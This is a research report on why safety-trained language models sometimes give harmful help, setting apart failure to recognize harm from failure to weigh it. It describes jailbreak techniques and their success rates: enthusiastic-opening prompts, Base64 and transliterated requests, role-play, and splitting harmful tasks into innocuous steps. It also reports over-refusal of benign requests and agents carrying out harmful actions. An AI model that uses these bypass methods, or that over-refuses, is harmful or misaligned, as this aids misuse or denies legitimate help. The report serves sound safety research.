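# Failing to recognize harm versus not caring about harm in language model safety failures

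## How language models are trained to refuse, and what a safety failure is

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud, and the models usually do. In this report, harmful compliance means that a model gives real help with a request its developers trained it to refuse. The model may have taken the request to be harmless, which seems to be a lack of ability, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway, which seems to be a problem with the model's goals. Both failures can produce exactly the same answer.

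### From predicting text to refusing requests

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers published every stage of the process, including pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer people. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an example in which OpenAI's base model GPT-3 was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model responded with more questions, including one about getting out of paying for a car, as though continuing a list.

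Instruction training makes an assistant out of a model that continues text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. Hired labellers first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. The labellers then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

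Refusal training uses the same methods with different examples. In the imitation stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, roughly 90,000 of 2.27 million prompts, about 4%, came from safety datasets. For the preference stage, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, describes a typical way to build the training pairs. The model answers each harmful prompt three times. If it produces both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two become a pair with the refusal marked as better, and training makes the refusal more likely relative to the unsafe answer. Nothing in the pair shows why the refusal is better, so a network could fit the data by learning what harm is, what refused prompts tend to look like, or some mixture of the two.

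OpenAI has moved away from plain refusal training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe that approach as teaching a model which prompts to answer fully and which to refuse outright, and they call it brittle when a prompt's wording hides the user's intent. For GPT-5, they scored the model's answer instead of sorting prompts into those two groups. The reward is *h* × *s*, where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, each between 0 and 1. For example, a very useful answer that seriously violates the policy earns 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a refusal that suggests a decent alternative might earn 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In a controlled comparison, this method made the model safer than refusal training did on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

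If someone asks an assistant how to shoplift from a grocery store unnoticed and it declines, that is a refusal. If the person rewrites the request, perhaps as a scene in a novel, and gets working advice, the rewritten prompt is a jailbreak. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack. If a store manager asks which signs of shoplifting new staff should watch for and the assistant declines, it has over-refused.

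Over-refusal, in which a model refuses a safe request, tends to be triggered by surface wording. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform, includes the question of how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a computer program. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes such prompts as "lexically unsafe but semantically safe". *XSTest* (2023), an early test suite, found that a version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 safe prompts in one category and partly refused the other. These errors suggest that a model can sometimes refuse without having understood much about harm.

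Failure rates have fallen a great deal since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single harmful requests and refused 0% of benign ones. With the instructions used on the company's own chat site, those figures were 99.53% and 0.34%. The line between refusal and harmful compliance is not sharp, so these results depend partly on grading. In many of the flagged answers about illegal drugs, the model discouraged use or refused the explicit question, but then gave procedural detail that a deliberately strict grader marked as harmful.

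### The chat template

An assistant still works by continuing text. Software converts the conversation into one sequence of tokens, using a fixed format called a chat template. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* shows that even two models built on the same base can use different formats. In its example, one model's format encloses the user's message in instruction markers, and the other's labels each speaker. A typical prompt contains a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's words, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's reply. Without that last marker, the model may continue writing the user's message.

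Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call the tokens that the template adds after the user's words post-instruction tokens. A model of this type processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so in the request "List three benefits of yoga.", the full stop is the first point at which the whole request is available. The model produces the first word of its answer from the final post-instruction token. The handful of post-instruction tokens are identical for every request, so any difference in what the model computes there must come from the earlier text. *COSMIC* (2025), a paper on locating refusal signals, gives this as a reason for measuring at the last five of these positions, saying that they pick up less of the request's subject matter and more of the preparation for a reply.

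There is some evidence that chat formatting affects refusal in particular. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models refused harmful instructions much less often when all post-instruction tokens were deleted. They take this to imply that refusal forms at those tokens, at least in some cases. That seems plausible, but deleting the tokens also departs from the format used in training, which might itself weaken refusals.

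### Activations, directions, probes and steering

The model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token at every layer. The list often has thousands of entries and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers widely suspect that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that moving an activation in one of these directions makes the model treat the text as, for example, more cheerful or more French.

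The commonest way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another. Take a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones (Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each), record the activation at the same layer and token position for all of them, and compute

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each μ is the mean activation of its set.

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two harmful requests give (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6). Two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score along this direction is its first entry times 0.6 plus its second entry times 0.8. The harmful mean scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, and the harmless mean scores 2.8. A new request with activation (2,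 1) scores 2.0, which is well below the midpoint of 5.3 and so on the harmless side.

That midpoint rule is a crude probe, meaning a simple classifier that takes activations as input. More often, researchers train the probe by having an algorithm choose the direction and threshold that best separate labelled examples. If a probe works on requests that weren't in its training data, the activations carry information that distinguishes the two groups, though the model may not use that information. Anthropic also runs probes on live traffic as one of its safeguards.

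Steering tests for use. The experimenter changes the activation while the model is running and watches what happens to the answer. In the notation of *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), adding a direction replaces an activation h with h + αr̂, where α sets the strength. With α = 5 the new request moves from (2, 1) to (5, 5), and its score rises from 2.0 to 7.0, among the harmful ones. Removing the direction means subtracting whatever part of h lies along it:

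$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

Here that gives (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. The rest of the activation is unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues found a direction of this kind that governs refusal in 13 open chat models. They computed a candidate at each layer and post-instruction position and kept the one that worked best in both operations. When they added the direction while Google's Gemma 7B was answering a question about the physical benefits of yoga, the model declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This shows that the direction has a causal effect on behaviour, but it does not establish what the direction represents. The model might have come to treat yoga as harmful, or it might have been pushed into refusing and then produced a reason.

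A difference of means also picks up any unintended differences between the two sets. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful instructions used to estimate a direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. When the experimenters measured a harm direction at the last token of the instruction, the identity of that token explained the readings in 71 of 75 training runs, so they dropped the direction as a comparison. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem when studying a small model's hedging on factual questions. The raw difference of means absorbed the topic of the question, while a trained probe concentrated on the opening words of the hedge. These results don't invalidate the method, but they mean that calling a direction "harmfulness" is justified only if the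 two sets of requests were well matched or further tests rule out explanations such as topic or final token.

### Failing to cope and pursuing the wrong thing

The distinction between lacking an ability and having the wrong aim appeared earlier in research on game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles expertly and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

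An agent that dies or gets stuck in a new situation is acting incompetently, which is called capability misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent instead showed goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues something its designers did not intend. (Langosco and colleagues first called this "objective robustness failure" and later adopted the term from Shah and colleagues.) The reward was correct throughout training, but it did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right", and the agent learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

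Shah and colleagues extended the idea of goal misgeneralization beyond reinforcement learning. Their definition requires that, in a new situation, the system still has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. By "goal" they mean what the behaviour accomplishes, so the system need not represent the goal internally or desire it.

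Shah and colleagues' list of examples includes InstructGPT's answer to a question about stealing from a grocery store, under the heading "Possible example". GPT-3 had rambled in response, but InstructGPT gave organized advice, despite its training to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Shah and colleagues speculate that this training contained few harmful questions, so "provide an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But they also note that OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so the labellers might have preferred this answer. In that case the feedback itself was at fault, which is a different problem, usually called goal misspecification. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that labellers had disagreed on such questions, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

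The classification affects which fixes are likely to work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that measures which normally improve generalization may be useless, or even harmful, against goal misgeneralization, since a system that understands the world better can pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Better comprehension should help if chatbots answer harmful requests because they misread them, but it may not if they read the requests correctly and answer anyway.

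InstructGPT's answer was fluent and relevant, but the failure could still be one of capability rather than goals. Writing good advice and noticing that the advice is for a thief are separate abilities, and a model could keep the first in a situation where it lacks the second. By Shah and colleagues' criterion, a model that cannot carry out the intended goal has failed in capability, however well it writes. Explaining why a model competently answered a request it should have refused therefore requires identifying which ability failed or which goal the model pursued instead.

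## Two explanations of a harmful answer and what each predicts

Suppose an assistant gives working shoplifting advice because someone asked for it as a scene in a novel. This would be a recognition failure if the model complied because it took the request, or its own answer, to be harmless, perhaps by reading the request as ordinary fiction. It would be a priority failure if the model recognized that the advice could cause harm because it would work in a real shop, but gave more weight to something else, such as the instruction to stay in the story.

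Both definitions are about what caused the harmful answer. If a model misreads a request but would have answered it even after reading it correctly, the misreading does not explain the answer.

A third possible explanation is transmission failure, in which the model represents the harm internally but the signal does not reach the computation that determines whether it refuses. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, describe a pattern that looks like this. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then measured how much the model's activations differed between the two. In successful role-play attacks, the difference stayed strong at the request but weakened at the tokens that introduce the reply. Reversing some of the internal changes caused by role-play restored refusal.

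*R1-ACT* (2025) concludes that reasoning models have enough safety knowledge but fail to activate it during complex reasoning. If a model could identify the harm when asked but represents no harm while it is answering, the case is borderline, and this report counts it as a recognition failure. A recognition failure therefore does not always mean that the model lacks the ability to recognize harm. Shah and colleagues credit a system with any ability that a better prompt would bring out, so by their criterion this model has the ability but did not use it.

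"Caring about harm" here means only that recognized harm changes what the model does, not that the model has feelings about it. The natural test is to change only how harmful a task is and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built such pairs of tasks in *SEAM* for agents, which are models that operate a computer on a user's behalf. In one task, the agent books a spa session for a client whose record states that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The hot tub is at 40 °C in the harmful version and 32 °C in the harmless one. If an agent books both, the danger has made no difference to its behaviour, but this shows a lack of care only if the agent had connected the client's temperature limit with the temperature of the tub.

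### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) presented the first influential version of this contrast. It proposed two reasons why safety training fails and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all much less capable than current models.

Wei and colleagues call one reason for harmful answers "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets safety against the other two. GPT-4 refused to say which tools would cut down a stop sign, but it answered when the prompt also told it to open with an enthusiastic phrase. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model followed this instruction because it looked harmless, and that it was then unlikely to refuse because refusals rarely follow such an eager opening in ordinary text. GPT-4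 complied with 22% of 32 harmful prompts under an attack of this type, and with 6% when the required opening was just "Hello!"

The other reason is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow instructions in forms where it never learned to refuse. Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in English but answered it in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the harmful prompts when both the request and the answer used this encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer here only because it usually could not read the request, and 91% of its responses were too confused to classify.

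Competing objectives resembles priority failure, and mismatched generalization resembles recognition failure. The match is loose because Wei and colleagues were describing what goes wrong in training, while recognition and priority concern what happens inside the model as it answers. GPT-4 might have decoded an encoded request, recognized the harm, and answered anyway only because its safety training did not extend to that format. That would be mismatched generalization without recognition failure. An enthusiastic opening might work by weakening the harm signal rather than outweighing it. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' internals and described their own confirmation as indirect.

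Refusal alone is poor evidence of caring about harm, as one of their side results shows. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack they tried, but it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play, so its refusals in that format did not depend on whether the request was harmful.

Researchers still use the two categories. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds groups for adversarial robustness and for mixed attacks. The most effective fixed attack on GPT-4 in *Jailbroken* was a mixed attack that combined both principles and succeeded on 94% of the 32 prompts.

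### A toy model

A simple rule makes the problem of telling the explanations apart more precise. It is an illustration, and real models need not compute anything like it. Suppose a model refuses when

$$w \times h > b$$

where *h* is the harm the model perceives, from 0 to 1, *w* is the weight that harm carries in the decision, and *b* is the pull to comply.

| Case | *h* | *w* | *b* | *w* × *h* | Result |
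|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal refusal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Refuses |
| Perceived harm falls | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Complies |
| Weight falls | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.36 | Complies |
| Pull to comply rises | 0.9 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Complies |

The last three cases produce the same output. A good measurement of *h* would identify the recognition failure, where *h* is 0.3 instead of 0.9, but it could not distinguish a low weight from a strong pull to comply. Refusals can't distinguish them either. Dividing both sides by *w* shows that the model refuses when *h* > *b*/*w*, so only the ratio of *b* to *w* matters, and doubling both would leave every refusal unchanged.

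Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, makes a related separation using refusal rates. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, compute

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, *F* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means that refusals separate the two groups better. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more readily. For example, a model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has *d′* ≈ 2 and *c* ≈ 0. If a new system prompt raises those shares to 93.3% and 30.9%, *d′* is still about 2 but *c* has fallen to −0.5. The model has become stricter without getting any better at telling the requests apart.

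A change in *d′* can't simply be read as a change in recognition and a change in *c* as a change in priority, because a change in recognition can also shift *c*. If a role-play setting lowered perceived harm, *h*, by the same amount for every request, the model would refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often, and this would appear as a change in *c*.

The measured threshold can also reflect factors unrelated to the decision. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Most models with a well-measured threshold said yes less often than the situations warranted. They then reversed the question for 16 models, so that "no" meant using the tool. In four of these models, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No".

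Even a correct measurement of *w* would not explain why *w* is low. One possible reason is transmission failure, where only part of the perceived harm reaches the decision. If 40% of a perceived harm of 0.9 gets through, the decision receives 0.36, the same as if the full signal had arrived and the model had given it a weight of 0.4. Telling the two cases apart requires measurements further along the path from request to answer.

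Another possible reason is that the model understands the facts correctly but has a different standard for which harms are acceptable. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) counted cases in which open-weight models scored at least 4 out of 5 for identifying a harm and at least 3 out of 5 for giving harmful guidance anyway. The rate was 4% for trafficking and 79% for surveillance. Models that gave little weight to harm in general would probably not show such a large gap. The tested models may treat surveillance as a real but tolerable harm, as many employers and governments do. Answering such a request is harmful compliance only if developers trained the model to refuse it. In that case the answer is a priority failure by the definition above, though it looks more like a disagreement over standards than a lapse.

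Some training methods explicitly require a model to draw this kind of line. The reward that Yuan and colleagues describe penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity, so a model trained on it has to learn how much harm is too much. It could learn a slightly wrong threshold even if it understood every request.

### Predictions

The table gives each explanation's simplest prediction for four kinds of evidence. The "different line" explanation is strictly a form of priority failure, but it has its own row because some of its predictions differ.

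| Explanation | Internal harm signal | Answer to "Is this harmful?" | Reasoning trace | General reminder about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition failure | Weak, as for a harmless request | No | Treats the request as harmless | Little effect, unless it prompts a closer reading |
| Transmission failure | Strong at the request, weak where the answer begins | Yes | May not mention the harm | May restore refusal by giving the signal another route |
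| Priority failure | Strong in both places | Yes | May name the harm and a reason to continue | Restores refusal if it adds enough weight |
| Different line | Present in both places | Yes, but acceptable | May call the harm tolerable | Little effect, unless it states where the line is |

A weak harm signal throughout the model's processing would favour recognition failure, provided that the probe really measures harm. A strong signal when the model reads the request counts against it. Transmission failure, in which the signal never reaches the decision to refuse, is harder to distinguish from priority failure, in which the signal reaches the decision but is outweighed. This is because any model that complies will probably show little sign of refusal by the time its answer starts. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compute one score for how strongly a model's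 activations indicate harm and another for how strongly its later processing pushes towards refusal. A high harm score with a low refusal score is consistent with both failures. To show transmission failure, an experimenter would need to find that the information about harm itself had faded before the decision.

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, asked models to judge jailbreak prompts and, separately, to answer them. Under one attack, Llama 3.1 8B judged 100% of the prompts harmful but resisted only 34%. Under another, which rewrites requests and nests them inside other tasks, Qwen2.5 7B judged 84% harmful and resisted 8%. This is weaker evidence against recognition failure than it looks, because asking for a judgment makes harm the topic and removes the pressure to comply. A model that recognizes the harm when asked may not have recognized it while answering.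 This is a particular concern for the nesting attack, which produced the weakest harm signals of the attacks Weng and colleagues compared when they measured three models processing it directly.

A follow-up question could help to identify a model whose standard for refusal differs from its developers'. If the model classifies a request as harmful, the experimenter can ask whether an assistant should refuse it. The answer should be no if the standards differ and yes if they match, even if the model has just complied with the request.

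**Reasoning traces.** If a model writes that a request is dangerous and then complies, it is hard to argue that it simply misread the request. Zhou and colleagues found that one DeepSeek model stated the conflict in its reasoning in 81–87% of the runs where it then did the harmful thing. A trace that doesn't mention the danger is much weaker evidence that the model missed it, because a model can represent something without writing it down. There is also little reason to expect a push towards refusal to build up as the model reasons. In six reasoning models, Weng and colleagues could read harmfulness from the activations throughout the trace, but the push towards refusal stayed weak until the answer began.

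**Reminders.** In the toy model, a reminder about safety raises the weight *w*. With *h* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, a model whose *w* has dropped to 0.4 refuses again once *w* passes 0.56. With *h* = 0.3, *w* has to pass 1.67, and the model will then also refuse every harmless request that looks equally suspicious. Recognition failure therefore predicts that a general reminder will either do little or cause a lot of over-refusal.

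Gupta and Tanwisuth tested eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models, with the requests held fixed. Prompts that stressed refusing made all 13 models refuse more readily than prompts that stressed answering. The kind of prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on *d′*. So reminders seem to act mostly on the threshold, at least for ordinary benchmark requests without jailbreaks. The three leading proprietary models were tested on only 28–30 requests each. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026), inserting reminders more freely into a model's reasoning made it slightly safer but raised its refusals of benign queries from 19.2% to 27.2%.

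Weng and colleagues took jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded against eight models and added a safety reminder after the request. The attack success rate fell from 95.97% to 30.45%, which seems to support priority or transmission failure. But a reminder to be *helpful* also reduced it, to 68.22%, so some of the benefit may come from interrupting the attack with extra text, regardless of its content.

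A failed safety reminder is also ambiguous evidence. In Ding and colleagues' tests of defences, a standard reminder barely affected the nesting attack on Qwen2.5 7B, and 98% of the answers still contained no refusal phrase. An instruction to put safety above helpfulness reduced that to 8%. The model may have recognized the harm all along and needed a clear ranking of its goals. But as originally described in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (2023), the method also has the model analyse the query's safety before answering, which could raise *h* as well as *w*.

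Stating the specific harm tests recognition better than a general reminder does, but the result can still mislead. In the SEAM tasks, the general-purpose open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 17.5–91.6% of runs when they had to combine the facts themselves, and in 1.1–22.0% when the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence. Proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI stayed at or below 3.6% even without the warning, though in three of the five configurations this was partly because they left many harmless tasks unfinished. The drop alone doesn't establish that the agents had failed to recognize the danger. They flagged it when asked about the same pages, and the same sentence stopped them much less often when they read it on screen than when it was in the user's instruction. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget limits, agents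 acted on those even less reliably. This suggests a general problem with using on-screen information in decisions, which is closer to transmission failure than to a low weight on harm.

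## Requests whose harm the model cannot see or misreads

A model can miss the harm in a request because it understands the language or encoding poorly, because the text contains no sign of the harm, or because the same words could come from an honest user or a dangerous one. Training the model to understand languages and encodings better would fix only the first problem.

### Encodings and languages the model reads poorly

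If a model can't understand a request at all, it usually can't help with it either, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's confused responses to Base64 showed. Poor comprehension causes harmful compliance only when the model understands enough to help but not enough to recognize the harm. Refusal rates alone can't identify such a model, so several 2026 studies measured comprehension separately.

In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) gave ten open models harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, then repeated them with the Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters and some of the English letters replaced by digits. On average, the models refused 93.2% of the requests in Arabic script but only 25.4% of the same requests in Latin letters. To test comprehension without giving a model the chance to refuse, Bin Safi showed it the altered request with four similar candidate meanings and recorded the probability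 it assigned to each answer letter. One small model, Qwen3 4B, picked the right meaning of the Latin-letter Arabic in 78.5% of trials but refused only 5% of those requests.

When models failed to refuse altered requests, they usually did not give harmful help. Of the responses to Arabic written in Latin letters, 64.2% were unrelated to the request, and no model gave specific harmful content for more than 4.5% of requests in any altered form. A benchmark that counts every response except a refusal as a successful attack would greatly overstate the danger here.

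The models could recover the meaning when asked, but they mostly failed to use it while answering. Bin Safi then had five models convert each request back to ordinary writing and answer their own conversion. Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and writing system, and for Gemma 3 4B on Hindi they rose from 34% to 86%. This fits the recognition explanation well, because the extra step changed how the model read the request without adding a reminder about safety. However, the largest model had only 27 billion parameters, and it had the highest rate of harmful answers to Latin-letter Arabic (4.0%). Models that read such text more fluently might give more real help with harmful requests.

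Ordinary translation provides some evidence for this. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages, each with a link to a web page that the model could open. In a separate test, the four smallest models correctly summarized the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0–48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. When these models opened the page, their answers to requests they had understood were about as harmful as their answers to the same requests in English. On requests they had misunderstood, the share of harmful answers fell from 63.8% to 53.7%, so poor comprehension made the small models somewhat safer.

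The share of harmful answers from four larger commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, rose from 46.5% in English to 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi. Both languages have plenty of training data, so poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation. *SpeechJBB* (2026) reports a similar pattern for spoken requests that mix languages. The models complied less often with harmless requests, which suggests that they understood less, yet harmful answers rose from 16.39% to 20.92%.

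A model can also refuse a harmful request without recognizing the harm. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced letters with look-alike characters in both harmful requests and harmless ones on the same themes. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. With the altered characters and a prompt stating that the text was encoded, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful encoded requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would make Llama look slightly safer than Qwen, even though Llama's refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

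These gaps vary widely between models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell by 46 percentage points from English to Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash kept good comprehension and a low attack success rate. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that average attack success in languages with little training data ranged from 1.16% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 37.22% for Mistral Nemo. The problem can almost disappear in widely used languages. GPT-5.4 mini refused at least 97.4% of harmful requests in every mixture of languages covered by *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026).

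### Why a model might decode a request without flagging it

The models in Zhang and colleagues' study could decode most of the look-alike text, so Llama probably didn't fail to separate harmful from harmless requests simply because it couldn't read them. One possible reason is mismatched generalization. A model may have learned to connect harm with refusal mainly in English, and the connection may be weaker in other kinds of text.

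Models do seem to use the same internal mechanism to refuse requests in different languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction from English prompts and removed it while models answered in 13 other languages. The models complied with substantially more harmful requests in all of them. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. But outside English, the models' activations often separated harmful requests from harmless ones poorly, so the shared mechanism may receive a weaker signal.

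Refusal directions don't always transfer to or from languages with very little data. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English direction cut compliance from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect in any language. Ivanova counted every response that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so some of the 92% in Tajik may be confused text. *TukaBench* (2026) reports that even harmless prompts draw more off-target answers in African languages than in English.

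Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that models often still represent a request as harmful after it is translated. Three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten well-resourced languages but 43.9% in six languages with little data, including Swahili and Burmese. Yet a harmfulness direction computed from the well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless requests. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one, though the harmful requests scored lower than they did in the well-resourced languages.

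Suppose, for example, that harmful requests in English score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses above 5. If the same requests in Swahili score 4 and 1, a cutoff of 2.5 would still separate them perfectly, but the model would refuse none of them. Aziz and colleagues recovered many refusals by adding the harmfulness direction, and languages with less data needed a larger addition.

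This evidence doesn't fully support the title of Aziz and colleagues' paper. If the score measures how much harm the model perceives, a score too low to trigger refusal means the model perceived less harm, which is at least partly a failure to recognize harm. An outside classifier's success doesn't change that. They also chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most, so the score may partly measure how ready the model is to refuse.

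*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) suggests that refusal depends mostly on early layers, while the harmful meaning of some disguised requests forms only in later ones. That meaning could therefore form too late to trigger the usual refusal, but early enough for the model to use it in its answer.

### Harm that the text does not reveal

Suppose that 1,000 people ask an assistant to export a customer table to a spreadsheet, in the same words, and one of them plans to steal the data. The assistant has no way to pick out the thief. For a request with text *x*, Bayes' rule gives

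$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid x)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{harmful})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

If thieves and honest employees are equally likely to write *x*, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the odds of harm stay at 1 to 999 however carefully the model reads. Giving more weight to harm can only make the model refuse more of these people, nearly all of whom are honest. A cautious model could ask what the export is for, but a thief could give a false answer.

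A user can deliberately hide a harmful project from a model by splitting it into ordinary-looking steps. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful office and computing tasks, such as falsifying audit records, and tested seven models acting as agents. Each agent received every task whole and, separately, as a series of about six steps. The researchers cleared the conversation between steps, as if each step came from a different account. Three safety classifiers, given each step alone, labelled about 97% of the steps harmless.

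Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3–96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks came in steps, the agents refused at least one step in only 5.5–16.6% of cases, and the share of tasks they fully completed rose from at most 2.8% to 42.7–68.3%. Their values are unlikely to explain the change, since the same agents had refused these tasks when they could see them whole. Most of the incomplete split tasks failed because the agent made mistakes, and refusals accounted for at most about a third.

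An agent that looked around might sometimes have found signs of the larger project, because changes from earlier steps stayed in the computing environment. A step falls outside the definition of harmful compliance if developers never trained the model to refuse it. In that case, the failure is not recognizing that the project as a whole is harmful, and preventing it requires a system that can examine several steps together.

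Tracking a user's requests over time could provide that view, though an attacker can spread them across several accounts or companies. Kothamasu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers split a cyberattack into subtasks for Claude Code. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that censoring individual answers cannot stop people from assembling dangerous knowledge from permitted pieces, and that effective defences will inevitably make models less useful to honest users.

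People can also conceal a harmful purpose by wording a request benignly. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) compares tasks in benign wording with tasks in openly malicious wording. Benign wording raised ratings of how actionable the models' help was by 0.86 points on average, with an increase for every model. This is the result one would expect if the models judge requests by apparent intent.

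### Dual-use questions and safe completions

Some questions are ambiguous even to a reader who understands every word. Yuan and colleagues describe two requests for the same technical information about igniting pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 treated one as a calculation and answered it in full, but refused the other, whose wording sounded slightly more suspicious. The information was equally dangerous in both cases. The model had tried to infer what kind of person was asking from wording that revealed little about them.

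In 2025, OpenAI began scoring answers for GPT-5, an approach it calls safe-completion training, and changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the earlier policy, the model refused prompts that sought instructions for wrongdoing or closely resembled ones that did. Under the new policy, what the model can say depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model learns to choose between a full answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It should still refuse someone who clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if the information itself would be allowed.

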